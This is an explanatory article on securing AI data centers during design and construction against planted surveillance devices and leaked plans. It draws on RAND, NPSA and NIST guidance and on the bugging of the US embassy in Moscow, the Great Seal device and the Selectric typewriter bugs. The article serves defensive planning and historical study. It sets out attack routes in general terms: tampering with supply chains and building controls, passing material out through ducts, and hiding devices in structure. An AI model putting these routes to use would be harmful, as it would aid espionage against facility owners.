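# Construction-phase security and covert surveillance in new AI facilities

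## What is exposed while a facility is designed and built

Construction-phase security means preventing adversaries from getting equipment into a building, or obtaining its plans, before anyone moves in. The construction phase runs from the first design drawing to the handover of the finished facility. Throughout it, architects, engineers, electricians, suppliers and officials have lawful reasons to read the drawings or walk the site, and many of them work for firms the future occupant has never heard of. The walls are also still open, so devices can be hidden inside the structure. The occupant may never look for a device inside a concrete floor, and one put there before the concrete sets may stay for the life of the building. The new US embassy in Moscow is the best-known case.

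A hidden device, or bug, is equipment that someone conceals in a building or object to collect sound, signals or data without the occupant's knowledge. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a narrower term, "implant", in its glossary as an electronic device or equipment modification meant to intercept information-bearing signals without authorization. A copied floor plan or a vendor password that nobody changed may be nearly as useful to an intruder as a hidden device.

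These old problems now affect the buildings where companies train and run frontier AI models. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model cost half a cent or less for about every 750 words. Operators are building AI data centers at an unprecedented rate, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges that these sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

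### From site to handover

The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) divides a building's life into stages 0 to 7, with handover at stage 6 and use at stage 7. A more useful division for security is by who holds the drawings and who is on site. Exposure begins with the choice of site, slightly before the building phase.

| Stage | Who has lawful access | What they could learn, plant or alter |
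|---|---|---|
| Site | Landowners, surveyors, investors, utilities | Learn the location, power supply and fiber routes |
| Design | Architects, engineers, consultants, planning officials | Learn room uses, cable paths and alarm positions; alter a specification |
| Procurement | Manufacturers, distributors, freight firms | Learn which equipment goes where; tamper with it before delivery |
| Shell | Concrete, steel and wall crews, inspectors | Plant devices in floors, columns and walls; leave openings off the record |
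| Fit-out | Electricians, cooling and cabling crews, controls installers, furniture suppliers | Plant devices in equipment and fittings; alter controllers |
| Testing | Commissioning engineers, vendors working remotely | Learn normal loads and weak points; leave accounts and settings behind |
| Handover | Departing contractors, incoming operator, maintenance firms | Keep drawings, passwords or remote connections |

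Even before construction begins, a foreign investor with a minority stake may hold a board seat or a right to unpublished technical information. The law firm WilmerHale explains to developers in *Data Center Security* (2026) that a US government committee can review some of these deals for that reason. More people become involved during design. RIBA's list of people who may influence a project's security includes insurers, suppliers, emergency services and community groups as well as the design team. Some drawings may also become public through the planning process. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British government's technical authority on physical and personnel security, advises owners to talk to planning officials early so that sensitive details do not end up on a public planning portal.

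Much of the exposure arises off site, during procurement. IAPS lists tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before installation among the techniques that defenders neglect. WilmerHale tells developers to establish where suppliers design, manufacture, assemble, program, update and service each critical system. A buyer trying to rule out tampering with a single chiller might therefore have to check six different places.

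While the shell is being built, someone with physical access can hide surveillance devices in the structure. A crew may leave a floor or column open for only a few days, but devices hidden there are the hardest to remove later.

Fit-out is the stage at which contractors install power, cooling, cabling, racks and furniture in the finished shell. It is probably the most exposed stage for an AI facility, because many trades work at once and next to the equipment an intruder cares about. According to NPSA's *Adopting a security-minded approach to building automation and control systems (BACS)* (2023), someone with physical access to a building's sensors, controllers and workstations can insert a foreign device, reprogram a controller or create a connection to the outside. NPSA adds that visiting contractors typically face minimal security scrutiny and may lack adequate supervision.

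Deliberate tampering and honest mistakes also look alike during installation. NPSA puts deliberate hostile acts on the same spectrum as errors and omissions in buying, installing and configuring the systems. A cable that isn't on any drawing may be an electrician's shortcut or a hostile act, and the owner has no easy way to tell which.

During testing, vendors' engineers need factory passwords and test accounts. At handover, NPSA wants the owner to replace every default password, remove the test accounts, and shut off any remote access that the approved security strategy does not include. If the owner skips this, former contractors can still get into the building's systems.

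### The parts of an AI facility

The data halls are the rooms that hold the computers, with long rows of racks full of AI chips and the cables that connect them. A frontier developer may use hundreds of thousands of chips in one cluster. At that scale, the halls resemble a supercomputer more than a company server room, so *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from NIST, builds on earlier threat analyses of high-performance computing. A model's weights are on these machines whenever the model is training or running.

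The electrical plant (transformers, switchgear, batteries and generators) and the cooling plant (chillers, pumps, pipes and ducts) surround the halls and reach into every one, so the people who install and service them have reason to go almost anywhere. NPSA warns that a person can climb through a large duct, and that an insider can use a small one to pass material out of a secure area without meeting the guards.

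Building control systems run this machinery. A building management system typically handles ventilation, temperature and humidity, and other systems handle doors, fire alarms and energy use. Owners increasingly connect these systems to save money. NPSA gives the example of an energy system that uses door-access data to cut heating and cooling on empty floors. The link may let an attacker move from the energy system to the door-access system and change who can enter.

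Outside lines reach the building through underground cable chambers, whose covers NPSA says are often overlooked. In shared data centers, many of these lines end in a meet-me room, where telecommunications companies physically connect their equipment and exchange traffic. The room is in practice part of the customer's security perimeter, though the customer does not control it, and some of the traffic there may be unencrypted.

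Control rooms and research offices matter because of the people in them. Control room staff monitor power, cooling, networks and doors, so anyone who can see their screens can follow what is happening across the site. Researchers use their offices to talk, write on whiteboards and argue about what to try next. These offices are usually in a different building from the chips, often in a different city, and an ordinary office contractor may have fitted them out.

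An AI company may also rent its data halls. According to NPSA, the operator looks after the perimeter, site and building in most arrangements, and customers should receive the security details under a confidentiality agreement when they tender. A tenant can therefore be responsible for model weights in a facility whose construction none of its staff observed.

### What an intruder may be after

An eavesdropper who wants to hear conversations will care much more about offices and meeting rooms than about data halls. RAND points out that a model's architecture (its structure before training begins) contains far less information than the weights, little enough to leave a company in an engineer's head. It is also small enough to say aloud. The weights run to terabytes, and IAPS notes that nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. A microphone in a conference room can therefore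 pick up research ideas, plans and perhaps an occasional password, but not the weights.

An intruder has to get close to machines and cables to collect data or keys. Encryption keys are an attractive target because they are tiny compared with the weights they protect, so even a slow, faint signal could carry one. Some of these signals need no planted transmitter because electronic equipment emits them in normal operation. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these unintended signals where they can reveal data, and NIST's *TEMPEST* entry limits the term to telecommunications and automated information systems equipment. It is less clear how practical such attacks are against an AI company. Attacks that exploit emissions drew some of the widest disagreement among the 32 experts RAND interviewed.

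An attacker who wants to learn the layout for later use may need only a set of drawings. This is very likely the easiest aim to achieve, since dozens of firms need the same drawings for legitimate work. Live data from the building also helps. NPSA describes a hypothetical criminal gang that gets into a site's control systems and uses what it finds there to plan a raid without first visiting the site.

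Preparing sabotage means arranging, during construction or later, a way to stop or damage the facility at a chosen moment. According to WilmerHale, US agencies warn that state-sponsored groups are already gaining access to critical-infrastructure networks to use in a future crisis. That warning concerns computer networks and is not evidence that anyone has built sabotage equipment into a data center. But attacks on networks can have physical effects. In October 2026, WilmerHale reports, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until stores had to throw out stock. A hall full of AI chips also depends on cooling.

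The right defense depends on the attacker's aim. Against forcible attack, such as theft or terrorism, NPSA advises owners to deter, detect and delay, because a few minutes of delay gives guards time to arrive. Against espionage, it recommends barriers, access control and detection as close as possible to the asset, and puts little weight on delay, since a spy who works unnoticed has time. The same seems true of a saboteur during construction, whose preparations fail if anyone finds them before they are needed.

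### Five levels of attacker, five levels of security

How far an owner should go depends on who might come. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill and proposed a security level to match each one:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically.
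- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-level groups, the kind a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Work on a standard has since begun with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which starts with items that need years of lead time, such as facility construction.

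The building phase matters below the top two security levels too, because hidden equipment is a serious concern even when the attacker is not a state. RAND's benchmark for SL3 already includes routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorized devices, and a supply chain that the company monitors and secures down to the air conditioners. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that physical and building-control weaknesses matter more as the attacker becomes more sophisticated. The most patient version of the threat, a device built into the structure, makes sense mainly for a state.

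RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, eavesdropping and supply chains, partly because fewer attackers use these methods and academics study them less. Any firm probability that a data center is bugged therefore goes beyond what these experts could agree on. RAND's report does conclude that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so even excellent software security does not fix a compromised wall.

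### Why late correction is hard

US intelligence agencies plan for the problem from the outset. A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building approved for the most closely held US intelligence. The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, sets uniform rules for SCIFs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) calls for coordinating security plans before designing the construction, ordering materials or awarding contracts. Civilian advice is similar. NPSA's preface to the RIBA guidance warns that a project team cannot simply add security as handover approaches, and IAPS finds that early measures are simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option.

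Security during construction matters partly because the finished building can conceal surveillance devices. An inspector can look into an open wall during construction, but afterwards must infer what is behind the surface or cut into it. Technical surveillance countermeasures, or TSCM, is the work of finding and defeating hidden devices; NIST's *technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM)* entry also covers exploiting them.

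Poor records make a finished building harder to search. Builders routinely depart from the drawings to avoid a pipe or work around a late delivery, and NPSA wants the security manager to review and approve every such change. Without that review, the building will have many innocent discrepancies, and a search team cannot reliably tell what should be there.

A stolen floor plan is harder to remedy than a stolen password because it stays accurate until someone changes the building's layout. Building control systems can also become hard to protect because they often run for longer than office computers. NPSA warns that aging ones may be unable to run current security tools, or may depend on second-hand spares of unknown origin.

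Searching a facility once it is running may also require the operator to shut down part of a hall, for example to open a ceiling above live racks or isolate a cooling loop. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that lost computing time already complicates decisions about containing and recovering from an attack. Losing that time is even harder to justify for a search that may well find nothing.

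Early planning has limits because, as RIBA notes, threats change between the first design stages and occupation. RIBA tells clients to keep the risk assessment up to date until the building opens and beyond. Some faults, like leftover accounts, are easy to fix on the last day. It is harder to change the structure, cable routes and room positions, most of which designers settle before the first delivery reaches the site.

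## The bugging of the new US embassy in Moscow

Soviet builders put listening equipment into the frame of the new US embassy office building in Moscow after work began in 1979, and the United States did not open the building until 2000. The US government classified the technical details. Most of the reliable public evidence comes from congressional reports, auditors' figures and one engineering study. Newspapers and magazines published much more, including the strangest claims about the building, usually citing unnamed officials.

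### The terms of construction

The Soviets gained much of their opportunity to bug the embassy through negotiation. Both countries had outgrown their embassies and, according to Time magazine, had been bargaining over new ones since 1963. On 16 May 1969 they agreed to exchange sites on 85-year leases. The Americans received ten acres near their old embassy in central Moscow, and the Soviets received Mount Alto, a hill in northwest Washington. The two governments gave themselves 120 days to agree on how the buildings would be constructed, but this took more than three years, according to *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012).

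The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the conditions of construction on 4 December 1972, while President Nixon was pursuing détente. A Soviet contractor would build the US embassy with Soviet workers and materials, and could make the structural parts in its own factories with no Americans present. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990), Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, called the use of Soviet labor and materials a fatal error. He found three justifications for it in State Department documents: sending American workers to Moscow would entitle the Soviets to send theirs to Washington, where they might spy; Soviet labor promised to be cheaper; and Soviet crews had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow.

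Arthur Hartman, the US ambassador in Moscow from 1981 to 1987, recalled in 1999 that a senior colleague, Walter Stoessel, had fought the clause on off-site manufacture. According to Hartman, the Soviet ambassador complained to Henry Kissinger, who ordered the Americans to sign. Hartman's account, published by ADST, an association that records the memories of US diplomats, is probably secondhand, since he took over the State Department's European bureau only in 1973.

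US officials also accepted a Soviet claim that local building practice ruled out pouring concrete on site, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* (1989). The foundation, a conservative think tank, was campaigning to take embassy security away from the State Department. Still, the Soviet claim looks false. The *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987), an engineering study by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), describes floor slabs cast in place in the same building.

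Two American firms, Skidmore, Owings and Merrill of San Francisco and Gruzen and Partners of New York, designed the building between 1973 and 1976. They chose its form, materials and structural system, but left the detailed structural design to the Soviets. The Soviet contractor therefore decided what went inside each column, and the Soviets then made the columns.

The American design team may also have included a Soviet agent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence states in its *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) that the US contractor employed a Soviet émigré as a design engineer and that he returned to the Soviet Union shortly after the project. The Heritage Foundation, citing a different Senate committee, describes a structural engineer who spent about five months on the design for the American architects and then disappeared. Soviet officials told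 Americans who asked about him that he had died of a heart attack. Investigators never established whether he worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Even if he did, he may have made little difference, because the Soviet contractor needed the drawings for its own work.

The Americans then gave up their best means of enforcing the terms. State Department officers had stressed that the two embassies should be built in parallel, but in March 1977 the department let the Soviets start building in Washington. It signed the contract for the Moscow embassy, with the Soviet state firm Sojuzvneshstrojimport, only on 30 June 1979. By then the Soviet housing in Washington was nearly complete, and the department allowed Soviet diplomats to move in. Hyde adds that the Moscow contract limited the Americans to nine supervisors on site, and that sometimes only five were present.

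### From the first warning to the halt

Soviet factories cast the columns for the eight-story building in one-story lengths and also supplied beams, floor planks and wall panels. Crews on the site welded the steel bars that stuck out of each column end to those of the next column, then filled the joint with grout and concrete. An American supervisor watching a crew join two columns could not tell what was inside them.

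Warnings came almost at once. The Senate committee dates the first clear ones to 1979. In 1980, about six months after work on the foundation began, a KGB defector named Victor Sheymov urged US intelligence to stop construction. As Hyde retells it, Sheymov described a plan in three rounds:

- Soviet factories would put devices into the concrete and steel before delivery.
- The KGB would tunnel to the foundation and, once the walls were up, send listening and video devices as high as the top floor.
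- Further devices would arrive in furniture and equipment as opportunities arose.

Sheymov first told this story publicly in 1990, after the building had become notorious. Hyde, who had followed the case from the Intelligence Committee, considered him credible.

US agencies obtained their first independent confirmation in 1982, and by June of that year the frame was standing. Stopping construction then would have saved three years of spending, but it was too late to keep devices out of the columns. The 1980 warning came early enough to help, though the factories may already have cast some of the parts.

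Construction continued regardless, and crews finished the outer brickwork in November 1983. On 17 August 1985 the acting American project director told the contractor to suspend work on the office building, which was about 65 percent complete.

Gertz's Washington Times story, *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* (1987), dates the workers' removal to August 1982, almost certainly a mistake for 1985. The Senate committee puts both the removal and the halt in the summer of 1985. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), dates the lockout to August 1985. Brickwork was also laid in 1983, which suggests the workers were still on site then. Gertz had just dated the first finds to 1982, and he or his editors may have repeated the year by accident.

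The date of discovery is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as discovery. Sheymov's warning came in 1980 and the first confirmation in 1982, but Hyde says US tests were not persuasive enough to stop the work until 1985. According to Gertz's sources, technicians obtained their first hard evidence only in late 1986, when they removed several devices from concrete columns and floor planks. By that account, they first recovered a device more than six years after Sheymov's specific warning.

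### What investigators found

After the lockout, American technicians searched around the clock. They assumed some of the bugs were live, so they worked in silence. They often worked in the dark because the power failed, and in the cold because the unfinished building had little heating.

The Senate committee concluded that the Soviets had embedded surveillance devices throughout the structure, and called this the largest and most sophisticated bugging operation in history. GAO, whose auditors did not visit Moscow, reports that inspections showed the building to be "permeated" with eavesdropping devices. Hyde's *Embassy Moscow* (1990), a second statement to Congress, adds that even the devices on the lower five floors were extremely hard to find and often sat inside structural parts. None of these three sources gives a count of the devices or explains how any of them worked.

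Robert Lamb, who ran diplomatic security at the State Department, later commented that the government had not expected the Soviets to use "the structure itself as part of the bugging." An ordinary bug is a foreign object, and a technician can take it out and leave the wall standing. In Moscow, officials came to believe that columns, beams and reinforcing steel were working parts of the system, which picked up sound or carried signals. The specific claims come almost entirely from the press and from later retellings:

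- Gertz's unnamed officials described coaxial cable, the kind that carries video, inside prefabricated columns, and microphones throughout the floor planks.
- They also described about 500 metal frames that held the brickwork to the building and formed one connected electrical network.
- They claimed that certain steel beams could pick up conversations, as well as the faint vibrations of code machines.
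- Church, in *The Art of High-Tech Snooping* (1987), a Time magazine article, mentioned reinforcing rods whose arrangement could turn pillars into antennas, unexplained cavities in walls, and cables that seemed to lead nowhere.
- Air & Space Forces Magazine, drawing on congressional reports and State Department histories, adds altered lengths of reinforcing steel that served as transmitters. It also says that workers threw loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors.

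The claims about location fit the official evidence fairly well. Hyde confirms that structural parts contained devices, and the National Bureau of Standards confirms that the Soviets made every structural element except the outer facing brick, which was American.

The claims about how the system worked are much weaker. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, investigated the building for the State Department and concluded in 1987 that the United States did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it. One of Gertz's sources admitted much the same. This makes it hard to put much trust in an anonymous description, from that spring, of sound-sensitive beams.

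Hartman was more skeptical than most. He recalled that a couple of suspicious objects turned out to be old cigarette packets in the cement. He also repeated a theory he had heard that microwaves would make the whole building resonate with the conversations inside. He had reasons to play the affair down, since Hyde accuses him of resisting security improvements throughout his time in Moscow, but his account of the cigarette packets is still believable.

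The engineers from the National Bureau of Standards, who did not look for bugs, found that most of the load-bearing structure was built as designed. The steel had no significant faults, and the concrete they tested was stronger than specified. The sloppy work was mainly in the brickwork and the joints between factory-made parts. Few of the wall-panel joints they examined were properly filled with grout and concrete. Some column joints looked sound from outside but had gaps that the engineers found only by drilling in and looking with a borescope, a thin viewing tube. In laboratory tests, incomplete joints of this kind lost up to 56 percent of their strength. Each gap was another possible hiding place for the searchers to check, whether or not the KGB intended it.

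### How the Soviets guarded their own site

An American company was building the Soviet embassy on Mount Alto during the same years, so the Soviets faced the same problem in reverse. They handled it very differently. The Senate committee compared the two sites:

| | Soviet practice in Washington | American practice in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Changed without warning during bidding; labeled rooms only as "office area" | Named almost every office, which showed where the sensitive areas were |
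| Concrete | Only concrete poured on site | Parts cast in Soviet factories with no US supervision |
| Materials | Inspectors checked everything before use and often stopped work | Looser inspection; the schedule came first |
| Supervision | About 30 people watching 100 workers | 20 to 30 Navy Seabees (construction troops) watching 600 to 800 workers |
| Movement | A fixed daily work plan and strict badge checks | No effective system |
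| Perimeter | Tight, with many cameras inside and outside | Sensors and cameras that "mishaps" soon disabled |

Each Seabee had between 20 and 40 workers to watch, while each Soviet watcher had three or four. The committee's figure for Seabees does not match Hyde's nine supervisors. The two may have counted different jobs, but on either count the Americans could not have seen much of the work.

The Soviet method slowed and annoyed the builders. In *Building the One Where Diplomats Place Walls*, Hanna, a manager at the American construction company, describes identity checks at the gate that sometimes took 30 minutes. After the Soviets complained of finding a bug, two of their people had to attend every concrete pour. They had already refused factory-made parts, so they could watch the concrete while it was still wet, before it could hide anything.

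The precautions seem to have worked, at least in part. Hartman said the Americans put small microphones into various bricks of the Soviet building, and the Soviets found every one and displayed them at a press conference. According to Hanna, the United States denied planting the bug that led to the stricter rules and accused the Soviets of staging an incident. If the two men were talking about the same episode, the denial was false. Either way, Hartman's account is good evidence that close inspection during construction catches devices. It doesn't show that the finished Soviet building was free of bugs, because Hartman may not have known about everything the Americans tried.

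### Why finding the devices later failed

The Americans had expected from the start that the Soviets would bug the building. "We had a strategy for finding it," Lamb told Congress in 1987. They would let construction go ahead, detect whatever the Soviets had planted, and neutralize it before moving in. Hartman remembered that American workers would also build the sensitive rooms, as a second line of defense. He said officials trusted those rooms to protect them and did not consider that someone might compromise the rooms too.

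The plan was reasonable by the standards of the 1960s. In 1960, the US ambassador to the United Nations displayed a microphone that the Soviets had hidden in a carved Great Seal, and said that Americans had recovered more than 100 similar devices from US buildings in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Schlesinger told Congress that the Soviets had once been far enough behind that American technicians could detect and neutralize their devices. By 1987, he said, the gap had closed, and in some areas the Soviets had been ahead.

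But anyone who judged American search teams by their earlier successes would have overrated them, because a list of recovered devices leaves out the ones nobody found. Hyde mentions microphones in the US consulate in Leningrad that had apparently worked for decades before Americans removed them, and the bugged typewriters that Americans discovered at the Moscow embassy in 1984 had been transmitting data for years.

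The search also came far too late, beginning in earnest only in August 1985, three years after the frame was complete. By then almost any piece of steel in the eight-story building might be suspect, and the technicians had no reliable record of what the factories had put inside it.

Even after a device was found, removing it might not be safe. Gertz's sources said in 1987 that some devices sat in major load-bearing parts and that tampering with them could weaken the entire structure. By 1990, according to Hyde, engineers had become worried that holes left by earlier searches had weakened the building, and continuing had become too slow and expensive. The original plan had treated detection as the difficult part and removal as routine.

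Even if the searchers had found every device, the diplomats could not have been sure that none remained. Sheymov had warned that the KGB liked redundancy so much that it transcribed the same conversation from different sensors. Hyde and Church both noted that eavesdroppers may leave a few devices for the other side to find, so that it relaxes. Each discovery could therefore mean that the searchers were nearly finished or that they had found a decoy. The Senate committee concluded that significant doubt about the building would always remain.

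Poor organization made all of this worse. Hartman complained that no central body brought the builders together with the intelligence agencies, and that the builders had no interest in what the Soviets might install. The Senate committee found that the State Department's security and building work was spread across at least three units. Charles Perkins, who sat on an advisory group on Moscow security from 1976 to 1981, said the group had recommended sophisticated precautions. According to Hyde, Perkins concluded that American officials must have rejected most or all of them. The State Department and the intelligence agencies later blamed each other. Hyde thought both were at fault, because the diplomats wanted their new quarters and wanted to avoid a quarrel with Moscow, and the intelligence agencies were too sure of their own skill.

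All this makes the building an extreme case. No sensible AI developer would let a hostile government manufacture its columns, and a data center in Virginia does not have 800 foreign state employees on site. But the timing of inspections matters there too. An owner who accepts sealed parts unchecked and relies on a sweep before opening day takes the same kind of risk as the Americans did in Moscow, though with much better odds. The Soviet practice on Mount Alto suggests that the same inspectors would achieve more by watching the concrete being poured than by sweeping the finished building.

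### What to do with the building

By 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million for the project. The State Department had originally estimated $75 million to $100 million for the whole complex, including housing, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). A later GAO review, *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), found that security revisions had been the most expensive changes, but it also lists inflation, missing materials, too few skilled workers and a Soviet contractor that ignored the schedule as causes of the project's financial trouble. The United States later billed the Soviets $29 million for shoddy work and delays, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Bills Soviets for $29 Million on Embassy Building*.

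The National Bureau of Standards estimated that all the structural repairs would cost less than $1.5 million at Washington prices and would take under a year if done in the United States. People talked about demolishing the building because of the bugs, not the structural defects.

In April 1987 the Senate committee recommended tearing the office building down and planning a secure one. The United States had spent about $23 million of a $65 million budget on it by then, and the committee argued that finishing it would waste more. Schlesinger spent five months on the problem and disagreed. He proposed replacing only the top three floors, perhaps with a new annex for the most sensitive work. By 1990 several remedies were in play, and Hyde collected the estimates:

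| Remedy | Estimated cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish down to the foundation and rebuild | $270 million | Expensive; might keep devices in the old foundation |
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Leaves five bugged floors below |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Leaves three bugged floors below |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million | Costs the most; needs more land and years of negotiation |
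| Finish it for unclassified work and create some secure space in existing buildings | $50 million | Provides little secure space; puts off the decision on an annex |

Hyde himself called these projections unreliable, and GAO warned that the $270 million figure might be too low because there was no building design yet and delay and inflation had already added about $13 million. GAO estimated that three alternatives to full demolition, including one that would turn the existing shell into apartments, would cost between $222 million and $336 million. Security items made up most of the cost of the demolition option.

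Much of the argument was about the lower floors. Opponents of demolition pointed out that no US embassy had protection for the whole building, so unclassified work could go on in the bugged part. Hyde replied that staff there could not keep quiet all day. They would let slip hints about secret work, and would reveal quarrels, schedules and personal weaknesses that could help the KGB choose whom to recruit. Some preferred living with old Soviet devices to risking better ones in a new building. Hyde answered that an old microphone is a problem for as long as it works, and that the United States had an 85-year lease.

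Crews could not use explosives so close to the new housing, so demolition would mean taking the building apart slowly, at a cost of about $10 million. The slow work would also let specialists study how the Soviets had hidden the devices and look for the same methods in other embassies. Hyde noted that the Soviets had insisted on similar construction terms for other countries' embassies.

President Reagan recommended demolition in October 1988, and the Bush administration reached the same conclusion in December 1989 after a second study. Congress refused to fund the demolition. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16 to 0 against the plan and preferred the $50 million option, while the House Appropriations Committee objected to the price. At the end of 1990, more than five years after the lockout, the shell still stood empty.

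### The KGB's plans and the new upper floors

In December 1991 the KGB chief, Vadim Bakatin, invited the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, to his office and handed him a thick file and a case of electronic devices. Bakatin said they were the plans for the bugging and the instruments the KGB had used. He hoped the Americans could now finish the building and move in. Strauss thought Bakatin was sincere, but replied that if he tried to use the building, people would assume the KGB had held back a quarter of the bugs.

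Bakatin's gift of the plans confirmed that the KGB had bugged the building, which it had denied for years. Soviet hardliners accused him of treason, which suggests that they thought the plans were real secrets. American officials remained suspicious, and in 1999 Hartman still did not know whether the Soviets had revealed everything. A technician could have used the plans to locate particular devices, and each one found in the right place would have made the plans more believable. But these checks could not have ruled out other devices that the KGB had left out of the plans.

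The political change in Moscow helped more than the plans did. In June 1992 the new Russian government agreed to let the United States finish the building to an American design, with American materials and a largely American workforce. The State Department was short of space and under pressure to save money, so it returned to Schlesinger's idea of replacing only the top of the building. In 1994 Congress gave final approval for $240 million.

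Construction on the project, nicknamed "Top Hat," began in September 1997. Crews demolished the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. The contractors needed top secret clearances and signed secrecy oaths. Armed American guards escorted the materials and furniture into Russia from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000, 31 years after the exchange of sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million.

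The embassy put sensitive work on the new floors and used the old floors below for public functions and low-security business, so it could open without anyone having to find every Soviet device.

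## Other buildings and furnishings bugged by builders, renovators or donors

The KGB had years to work on the frame of the new Moscow embassy. In other cases, intelligence services seem to have needed only a gift to an ambassador, half an hour alone with a typewriter, or a contract to renovate some offices. The evidence is strongest for two kinds of Soviet device, which American technicians took apart and the US government later put on public display. The accusations against China, Australia and the United States rest mostly on insiders and unnamed officials, and no government has admitted to them.

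### A carving on the ambassador's wall

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, the carved Great Seal that the Americans would display at the United Nations in 1960. It passed a routine X-ray check, and Harriman hung it in his office at Spaso House, the ambassador's residence. It was still in the house when George Kennan became ambassador in 1952.

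A metal cylinder about two centimeters across sat behind the wooden eagle. It had a rod antenna on its side, a very thin metal membrane closing one end, and no battery. According to the National Security Agency's exhibit page *Cold War* (2021), Soviet operators beamed radio waves into the office from a van parked outside. The antenna caught some of that energy and fed it into the cylinder.

A hollow metal cylinder responds most strongly to one radio frequency, much as a bottle hums at one pitch when someone blows across its mouth. In this device, that frequency depended partly on the tiny gap behind the membrane. When someone in the room spoke, the sound moved the membrane, which changed the gap and therefore the frequency. The signal returning from the antenna grew slightly stronger and weaker in time with the voice, and a receiver outside could turn those changes back into speech.

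Calculations from the published dimensions suggest that ordinary conversation moved the membrane by only about ten nanometers. That would have shifted the frequency by less than 0.002 percent and changed the strength of the returning signal by perhaps 7 percent, which receivers of the period could track. The signal probably came back at a multiple of the beam's frequency, because echoes from the house and the trees would otherwise have drowned it out.

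The device emitted no signal when its operators switched off the beam. American technicians usually swept the house after hours, when there was no conversation worth listening to. In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security officer, asked Kennan to spend an evening pretending to work. The Soviets turned on the beam while Kennan dictated to his secretary, and the Americans picked up the transmission and traced it to the carving. NSA's *“The Thing” and I* credits Bezjian and Sam Janey, the embassy's personnel officer, with the discovery.

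The Americans had had the carving for seven years, although the CIA refers to six years of possible losses and says it is difficult to determine what the Soviets learned. Engineers still disagree about some of the device's technical details, but there is no real doubt about who made it or how it got in.

### The typewriters

Soviet technicians later bugged ordinary office typewriters in transit to the same embassy. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) draws on internal records and interviews with the people who found the bugs. Maneki wrote it as an NSA historian, so it is the agency's account of its own success, but it also records a good deal of luck and several American mistakes.

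In August 1983 the NSA learned that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that the Soviets would not have gone to such expense for a single device. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan, code-named GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment in the U.S. embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. Examining them there allowed a more thorough search and was also safer, because, Maneki writes, the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs.

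The staff had 100 days to make the exchange. The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams often did not match the equipment suppliers had delivered. Ambassador Hartman learned of the project from a handwritten note and told embassy staff they were getting an upgrade. About ten tons of equipment went in and eleven came out, most of it carried by hand because the Soviets had cut the power to the elevator for what they called maintenance. The embassy needed 250 typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50, so it replaced only those in the most sensitive areas.

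In Maryland, about 25 people inspected each machine, X-rayed it and compared the images with a known standard. Many expected to find the bug in the cipher equipment. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had memory circuits, but the location of the circuits persuaded them that it was. He later said that he had been lucky, and that after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it.

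Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment contained bugs. Inspectors then found seven more in Moscow and three in the US consulate in Leningrad, bringing the total to sixteen.

A Selectric types with a ball covered in characters, which small metal arms turn by moving in a different combination for each character. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with versions that had magnets in their tips. Sensors in the bar detected the arms' movements, and a transmitter sent the results to a listening post in short radio bursts. The bug missed spaces, backspaces and hyphens because the ball did not move for them. It also left some other characters ambiguous, but NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could have used probability to recover the text.

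The first of the sixteen machines reached Moscow in October 1976, so the Soviets used the bugs for about eight years. Much of the American search equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect such short bursts. Soviet operators could also switch the bugs off during an inspection, and they placed the transmissions in the same band as Soviet television stations.

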